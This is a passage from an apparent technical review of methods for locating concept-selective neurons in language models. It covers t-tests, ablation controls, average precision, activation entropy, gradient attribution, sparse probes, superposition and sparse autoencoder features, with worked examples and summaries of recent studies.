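The result for the bottom units is less strange than it sounds, because these units distinguish hard sums from easy ones just as the top units do, but in the opposite direction. The main text describes them as the units with the lowest activation during the task, which suggests that they were inactive, but according to the appendix they are the units with the lowest t. The lowest t values are large negative ones, from units whose values were clearly higher for easy sums than for hard ones. Some of these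 units may even respond strongly to hard sums with a negative value. Units that don't distinguish the conditions have a t near zero and are in the middle of the ranking.

The bottom units are therefore a poor control, and their effect on the maths questions isn't evidence that inactive units matter. The comparison with random units doesn't have this problem and is stronger evidence against the method, as is the finding that the arithmetic localizer was better at identifying units that matter for theory of mind.

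The small number of stories may be part of the explanation. With ten stories per condition, the top 1% of units would all have a t above about 2.6 and a Cohen's d above 1.1 even if no unit distinguished the two kinds of story. Many of the selected units may have been selected by chance, in which case ablating the selected units is close to ablating random ones. Chance can't explain the arithmetic results as easily, because there were 100 sums of each kind. But those sums differ in the size of the numbers as well as in difficulty, so a unit that responds to three-digit numbers would also pass the t-test.

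#### Larger localizers for theory of mind

Tsvilodub and colleagues addressed the shortage of stories by having GPT-5 write 100 new items for each condition of four localizers based on brain-imaging studies, 1,400 in all. The localizers covered false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral responsibility. They ran Welch's tests on the outputs of transformer blocks at the last token before the answer, and kept the units that were significant after correction. If more than 1% of units were significant, they kept the 1% with the largest absolute t.

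Their control set had the same number of units, with the t values closest to zero. Unlike the bottom units of Jamaa and colleagues, these units respond about equally to both sides of the contrast, though they aren't matched by layer or size. They set both kinds of units to zero in 20 models and tested each model on 19 to 24 datasets covering theory of mind and pragmatics (understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words).

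Across all models and localizers, ablating the selected units lowered theory of mind performance by 0.25 on the scale of the study's regression, with a 95% credible interval of 0.14 to 0.35. That was 0.06 more than ablating the control units (0.02 to 0.11). The difference is probably real, but ablating the control units, which had no preference, still did about three quarters as much damage. Without this control, researchers would have attributed the whole 0.25 to the units' selectivity for theory of mind. The results for pragmatics were similar, with a drop of 0.30, which was 0.07 more than the control.

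The evidence that the damage was specific is weaker. Performance on two tests of general language ability didn't fall credibly, but the study couldn't show that it fell less than performance on pragmatics did. The selected units also mattered about as much for keeping track of objects in a story, which many theory-of-mind questions require. Only the false-belief and economic-game localizers found units whose ablation did more damage than ablating the controls. The communication localizer did not, even though the units its pooled version selected also distinguished the two conditions on held-out items in at least eight of ten splits of the data.

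### Choosing neurons by their effect

Han and colleagues found much more specific effects, and theirs is the only one of these studies to ablate MLP neurons. They selected the neurons using the score from the start of this section, activation difference times gradient, rather than t-tests. This score favours neurons that influence the answer.

They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of prompts with different right answers, such as "The keys on the table", which needs "are", and "The key on the table", which needs "is". For each task, they took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model. They then ran the model on a different task and patched those neurons with their values from the other prompt in that task's pair.

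Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different ones. Ablating neurons from language tasks lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks from other domains. The contrast was weakest for social reasoning, where the drops of 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 points outside it were not significantly different.

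This design has a better control than random neurons. The arithmetic neurons have a large effect on arithmetic, so if ablating them hardly affects grammar, it isn't because they are unimportant in general. The animal and tool neurons in the running example would control for each other in the same way.

In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also compared all three types of ablation. The first number in each cell is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks from the same domain, and the second is the drop on tasks from other domains:

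| Domain of the ablated neurons | Patched | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Patching did the most damage, as expected, because it supplies evidence for the wrong answer, so drops from patching in one study can't be compared with drops from zero ablation in another. Zero ablation hardly affected the other domains, so the general damage that Hanna and colleagues warn about seems to be a much smaller problem for sets of MLP neurons this size than it may be for residual-stream units.

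The number of neurons ablated matters too. When Han and colleagues patched the top 5% of neurons in the same model instead of the top 0.1%, accuracy fell by 43.0 points within a domain and by 16.6 points outside it. The ratio between the two drops shrank from about 9 to 2.6. Ablating animal neurons chosen with a loose cut-off could likewise hide a real difference between animals and tools.

None of this shows that t-tests would have found the same neurons, and the domains are far broader than animals or tools. One of the eight language tasks does come close to the running example. The model has to continue a list of gems with the word "gems" and a list of trees with the word "trees". But the study adds up each neuron's scores over all the examples in a task, so its results can't show whether different neurons matter for gems and for trees.

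## Other ways to find such neurons, and whether single neurons are the right place to look

Han and colleagues chose their neurons with a gradient score instead of t-tests, and researchers use several other scores. Some of these find neurons that a t-test misses. Most still depend on a distinction such as animals versus tools showing up in single neurons, and researchers disagree about how often that happens.

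### Ranking the words by activation

Average precision measures how well a neuron's activation sorts one category to the top of a list. The researcher ranks all 40 words by activation, from highest to lowest. At each tool, they calculate what share of the words so far are tools, then average these shares over all the tools. If a short list has three tools, at ranks 1, 2 and 4, the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so the average precision is 0.92. A neuron that ranks every tool above every animal scores 1. A random order of 20 tools and 20 animals scores about 0.5.

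AUROC, another common score, is the probability that a random tool word has a higher activation than a random animal word. The rank-sum test is based on the same quantity. Average precision instead gives most weight to the words with the highest activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is +2 for half of the tools, −2 for the other half and near zero for animals. Its t statistic is about zero and its AUROC is 0.5, but its average precision for tools is 0.72.

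But average precision depends on the sign of the activation. A neuron whose activation is −3 for every tool and near zero for every animal scores 0.32 for tools and a perfect 1 for animals, so the search would list it as an animal neuron.

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, used average precision to look for units that respond to the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They used the 60 short statements of a standard questionnaire, 12 for each trait. They put each statement into a prompt asking for the name of the trait and recorded every MLP unit's pre-activation at the last token. They then scored how well each unit's pre-activation ranked one trait's statements above the other 48. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, has gated MLPs, so these pre-activations are not the down-projection's inputs.

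The top 1,000 units for each trait were concentrated in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. Some of them probably ranked that high by chance. Even if no unit responded to the traits, the top 1,000 in a t-test comparing 12 statements with 48 would have a Cohen's d of at least about 0.95. The paper doesn't describe checking the ranking on held-out statements.

The lists for different traits overlapped far less than independent random lists would, which Harada and Hamada take as a sign that the traits have largely separate units. The scoring method explains part of the low overlap, because a unit whose activation ranks extraversion statements first can't also rank agreeableness statements first. Even with random activations, ranking units by difference in means would give top-10% lists that overlap only about 40% as much as independent ones.

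### Counting how often a neuron is active

Comparing four categories in pairs takes six t-tests per neuron. Studies of language-specific neurons, which often compare many languages, tend to use activation-probability entropy instead. For each category *k*, the researcher measures $r_k$, the share of tokens at which the neuron's activation is positive. Dividing each share by the sum of all the shares gives $p_k$, and the score is

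$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

A low score means the neuron is active mostly for one category. If a hypothetical neuron is active for 60% of tool words and for 5% each of animal, plant and vehicle words, $p_k$ is 0.8 for tools and 0.067 for each of the other three categories, and *H* is 0.72. A neuron that is active equally often for all four categories has the maximum *H*, 1.39.

*Language Arithmetics* chose neurons this way for 21 languages. It switched off the neurons for a question's language and raised the activations of those for another language, which made Llama-3.1-8B answer in the other language in up to 55.4% of trials.

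The score ignores everything about an activation except whether it is positive. A neuron whose activation is always near 5.0 for tools and near 1.0 for everything else gets the worst possible score, even though a t-test would find it. The score also needs a lot of text, because with 20 words per category each $r_k$ can change only in steps of five percentage points.

Another problem is that the entropy score works less well in gated models when it uses the neuron's actual activation, which is the product of the gate and the up-projection. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* found that this product is positive about 50% of the time in every language, so the entropy is nearly the same for all neurons. The gate's output is positive about 25% of the time, and the rate varies between languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating a language's neurons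 did 22.8 times as much damage to that language as to other languages when the score used the gate, and 4.5 times as much when it used the product.

The study's own method measures how much a neuron's activation distributions for different languages overlap, including their negative parts. It gave a ratio of 273.7 for the gate and 193.9 for the product. Between 63% and 72% of the English neurons it found had a negative average activation on English text, so a score based on positive activations would have missed them. As a control, the study shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations, which did about 1% as much damage.

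### Scoring influence on the output

The score that Han and colleagues used, activation difference times gradient, can be misleading if the model's output responds strongly to small activations and then levels off. Integrated gradients raises the activation in steps from a baseline, usually zero, to its actual value, averages the gradient over those steps, and multiplies the result by the total change in activation.

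*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* used integrated gradients to find neurons in Llama-3-8B that influence whether the next word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. It treated each output of the up-projection as a neuron, although that output is only one factor in a gated neuron's activation. The search used 2,400 unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus, of which 1,000 continue with a noun, 1,000 with a verb, 250 with an adjective and 150 with an adverb.

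For each sentence, the study took the top 5% of neurons in every layer. For each word class and layer, it then kept the 100 neurons that appeared most often, which left 6,623 neurons. A chi-squared test checked whether each one appeared unusually often for some word classes. Suppose a neuron appeared in 240 sentences. If word class made no difference, about 100 of these would be noun sentences, 100 verb, 25 adjective and 15 adverb. If the actual counts were 40, 170, 20 and 10, then

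$$\chi^2 = \frac{60^2}{100} + \frac{70^2}{100} + \frac{5^2}{25} + \frac{5^2}{15} \approx 88$$

A value above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level, and 5,228 of the 6,623 neurons passed. The study mentions no correction for multiple tests, but only about 330 should pass by chance. However, choosing the most frequent neurons for each class beforehand makes their counts look more uneven than they are.

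Next, the study disabled all 5,228 neurons, about 1.1% of the total, and checked how often the predicted next word changed to a different word class:

| Original word class | Selected neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

The gap is large, but random neurons are a weak control. The study selected neurons with a strong influence on the model's predictions, and disabling influential neurons of any kind could change the next word and therefore its class. The 1,395 influential neurons that failed the chi-squared test would be a better control. Because the study disabled the neurons for all four classes together, we also can't tell whether disabling only the verb neurons would leave noun predictions intact.

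### Neurons that separate the categories only together

A test that looks at each neuron's activations separately can miss a difference that two neurons carry together. These are the invented activations of neurons P and Q at eight words:

| Word | P | Q | P − Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| goat | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| otter | 3.0 | 3.1 | −0.1 |
| hen | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| hammer | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
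| chisel | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| ladle | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| spade | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.3 |

Comparing tools with animals gives a t of 0.22 for P and −0.22 for Q, so neither would pass any reasonable threshold. The difference P − Q has a t of 4.9, and a cut-off at 0.2 classifies all eight words correctly. With 20 words per category in the same pattern, the two neurons would still have t statistics of only about ±0.5, while the difference would have one above 10.

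P and Q both vary mainly with something unrelated to the categories, such as word frequency, and subtracting one from the other removes that variation. Later layers can use the same difference. If a later neuron's input weights have a dot product of 1 with P's output vector and −1 with Q's, P and Q together add P − Q to its input, ignoring normalization.

A linear probe, such as logistic regression, finds such combinations by giving every neuron a weight and predicting the category from the weighted sum. Here it would give P a positive weight and Q a negative one. Their t statistics can't both be exactly zero, because no weighted sum can perfectly separate two categories if every neuron has the same average in both.

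A sparse probe adds an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and pushes most weights to exactly zero. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) describes a two-stage version that it credits to Gurnee and colleagues (2023). An L1 probe selects the neurons, then a second probe, fitted to those neurons alone with a milder L2 penalty, estimates how well they predict the category. The second stage helps because the L1 penalty also shrinks the weights it doesn't remove.

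Probes overfit far more easily than t-tests. With 458,752 neurons, a linear probe can almost always separate 40 words perfectly, whatever their labels. Even a probe that uses only two neurons can overfit, because the model has about 105 billion pairs to choose from. If the researcher assigned the labels "animal" and "tool" at random, we should still expect at least 30 pairs to separate all 40 words without error. A probe's accuracy is therefore informative only when it is measured on held-out words.

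Good accuracy on new data doesn't show that the neurons a sparse probe selects are unique. The sparse probes in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* detected false statements in two models, but in Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with other neurons. The t-test is better for listing all the neurons that respond to tools, because it tests each neuron separately.

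### Superposition and testing directions

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, or pattern of activation across neurons, and letting these directions overlap. Researchers usually trace this idea to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022.

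For example, two neurons can represent three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, the activations measure −0.5 along each of the other two directions, and a ReLU turns that into zero. If the first two features are active together, each measures 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely active at the same time.

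Superposition can hide a category from neuron-by-neuron tests even when the model represents it clearly. Suppose 100 neurons each have a d of 0.3 between tools and animals. With 20 words per category, each would have an expected t of about 0.95, so hardly any would pass. If their variation within each category is independent, the sum of their activations has a d of 3 and an expected t of about 9.5.

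The researcher can test a direction instead of single neurons. One way is to average the residual-stream vectors for the tool words and for the animal words, subtract one average from the other, and measure how far each held-out word lies along the resulting direction. This takes one t-test per layer instead of 14,336. *AdaptiveK* (2025) lists studies that found directions for truthfulness, political ideology and the state of a game, and one that controlled whether a model's text was positive or negative by changing a single direction.

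Testing a direction is useful even if the goal is to find neurons. If the direction separates held-out words in a layer where no neuron passes, the layer distinguishes animals from tools, but the difference is probably spread over many neurons. However, a direction can combine every property that differs between the two word lists, so the checks for frequency, word form and other categories are just as necessary.

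### Running the t-test on autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns many directions at once from unlabelled activations. It is a small network that turns a model's activation vector *x* into a longer vector *f* and then reconstructs *x* from it:

$$f = g(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b$$

Here *g* is a nonlinearity and *b* is a learned offset. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most entries of *f* at zero for any one token. Each entry is a feature, and researchers hope that different concepts will have different features.

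To run the same t-test on SAE features, the researcher records *f* at the target token instead of the MLP activations, and still averages by word, corrects for multiple tests and checks held-out words. Many features will be zero at all 40 words, so the script should drop them first. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a similar procedure for classifying texts. It excluded constant features and ranked the others individually by how much knowing whether a feature was active revealed about a text's category. It repeated the ranking on each training portion during cross-validation, which avoids circular selection.

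SAE features don't necessarily match a researcher's categories any better than neurons do. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, studied the 131,072 features of an SAE for layer 30 of Llama-3-8B. For each of 17 parts of speech, they looked for the smallest group of highly weighted features such that at least 95% of the words activated at least one feature in the group. They found compact groups, with 498 different features in total, but no general one-to-one match between features and parts of speech.

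The groups were stable but not very selective. Most covered at least 95% of their part of speech in new text, but they were often active for other parts of speech too. On simple test sentences such as "There is a dog", they detected 94% of the labels they should have, but only 19% of their detections were correct.

A probe on the SAE features identified the part of speech with 88% accuracy, compared with 92% for a probe on the residual stream in the same layer. A probe on the original token vectors, which contain no information about context, also reached 88%, so a probe can match the SAE result from word identity alone. Bondielli and colleagues argue that memorizing words isn't the whole explanation, because accuracy fell to 54% when they assigned each word a random part of speech.

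### Evidence in favour of single neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that researchers have given up on neurons too soon. They compared how many neurons and how many SAE features a circuit needs, where a circuit is a set of units sufficient to reproduce a particular behaviour. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with four sentence patterns such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each pattern, they ranked the units on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs.

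To test a circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with its mean value and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb. If *m* is the difference in score between the correct and incorrect verbs, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

"Nothing" means that every unit is set to its mean value. If *m* is 5.0 for the whole model, 0 for "nothing" and 4.5 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. They also ablated the circuit itself, which should remove the preference if the circuit includes everything important.

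About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, roughly as few units as the SAE circuits needed. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they used the MLP block's outputs instead of its neurons. The choice of gradient score also mattered. With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. The gap closed with RelP, which treats parts of the model, such as its nonlinearities and attention weights, as fixed when computing the gradient. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

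In a second experiment, they traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

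These results show that a few neurons can be enough for a task, but the same neurons may do unrelated things in other tasks. The direct comparison with SAEs covers only one grammatical rule, in simple sentences with a clear right answer that the researchers could measure. But other recent work suggests something similar. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that computation is sparse in the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger and newer model. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoders, which are like SAEs but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input, and describe many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise".

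For animals and tools, it therefore makes sense to start with neurons, which need no extra training and have no reconstruction error. If the t-tests find few selective neurons, but a direction still separates held-out animal words from held-out tool words, SAE features are a reasonable next step.

### Information that a neuron encodes and information that the model uses

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, distinguish information that neurons encode, which a classifier could read from their activations, from information that the model uses. They found that the two differ, so a neuron ranking that is good for one purpose can be poor for the other.

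T-tests, average precision, entropy and probes measure what is encoded, whether they are applied to neurons, directions or SAE features. Gradient scores estimate what the model uses, and ablation tests it.

In Harada and Hamada's personality study, changing units could change a probe's prediction without changing the model's answer. In layer 16, they took the top 30% of units for each trait, raised those for a target trait and suppressed those for the correct one. For some traits, a linear probe on the residual stream then predicted the target trait more than 80% of the time. When they changed units in that layer alone, the model itself almost never answered with the target trait. Changing the top 30% of units throughout the model, about 138,000 per trait, produced the target answer at most about half the time, and the model often gave a third trait instead.

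The choice of method therefore depends on the question:

| Question | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does a neuron's average activation differ between two categories? | t-test on word averages | Misses differences spread over several neurons |
| Are a neuron's highest activations mostly for one category? | Average precision | Depends on the sign of the activation |
| Is a neuron active mainly for one of many categories? | Activation-probability entropy | Ignores the size of activations and needs a lot of text |
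| Can a few neurons together identify the category? | Sparse probe, tested on held-out words | Other neurons might do equally well |
| Does a layer distinguish the categories at all? | Linear probe or direction, tested on held-out words | Doesn't identify individual neurons |
| Does a learned feature match the category? | t-test on SAE features | Depends on how well the SAE represents the model |
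| Which neurons probably influence a particular answer? | Gradient attribution | Only approximates the effect of changing them |
| Does the model need these neurons for the category? | Ablation with matched controls | Other neurons may compensate |
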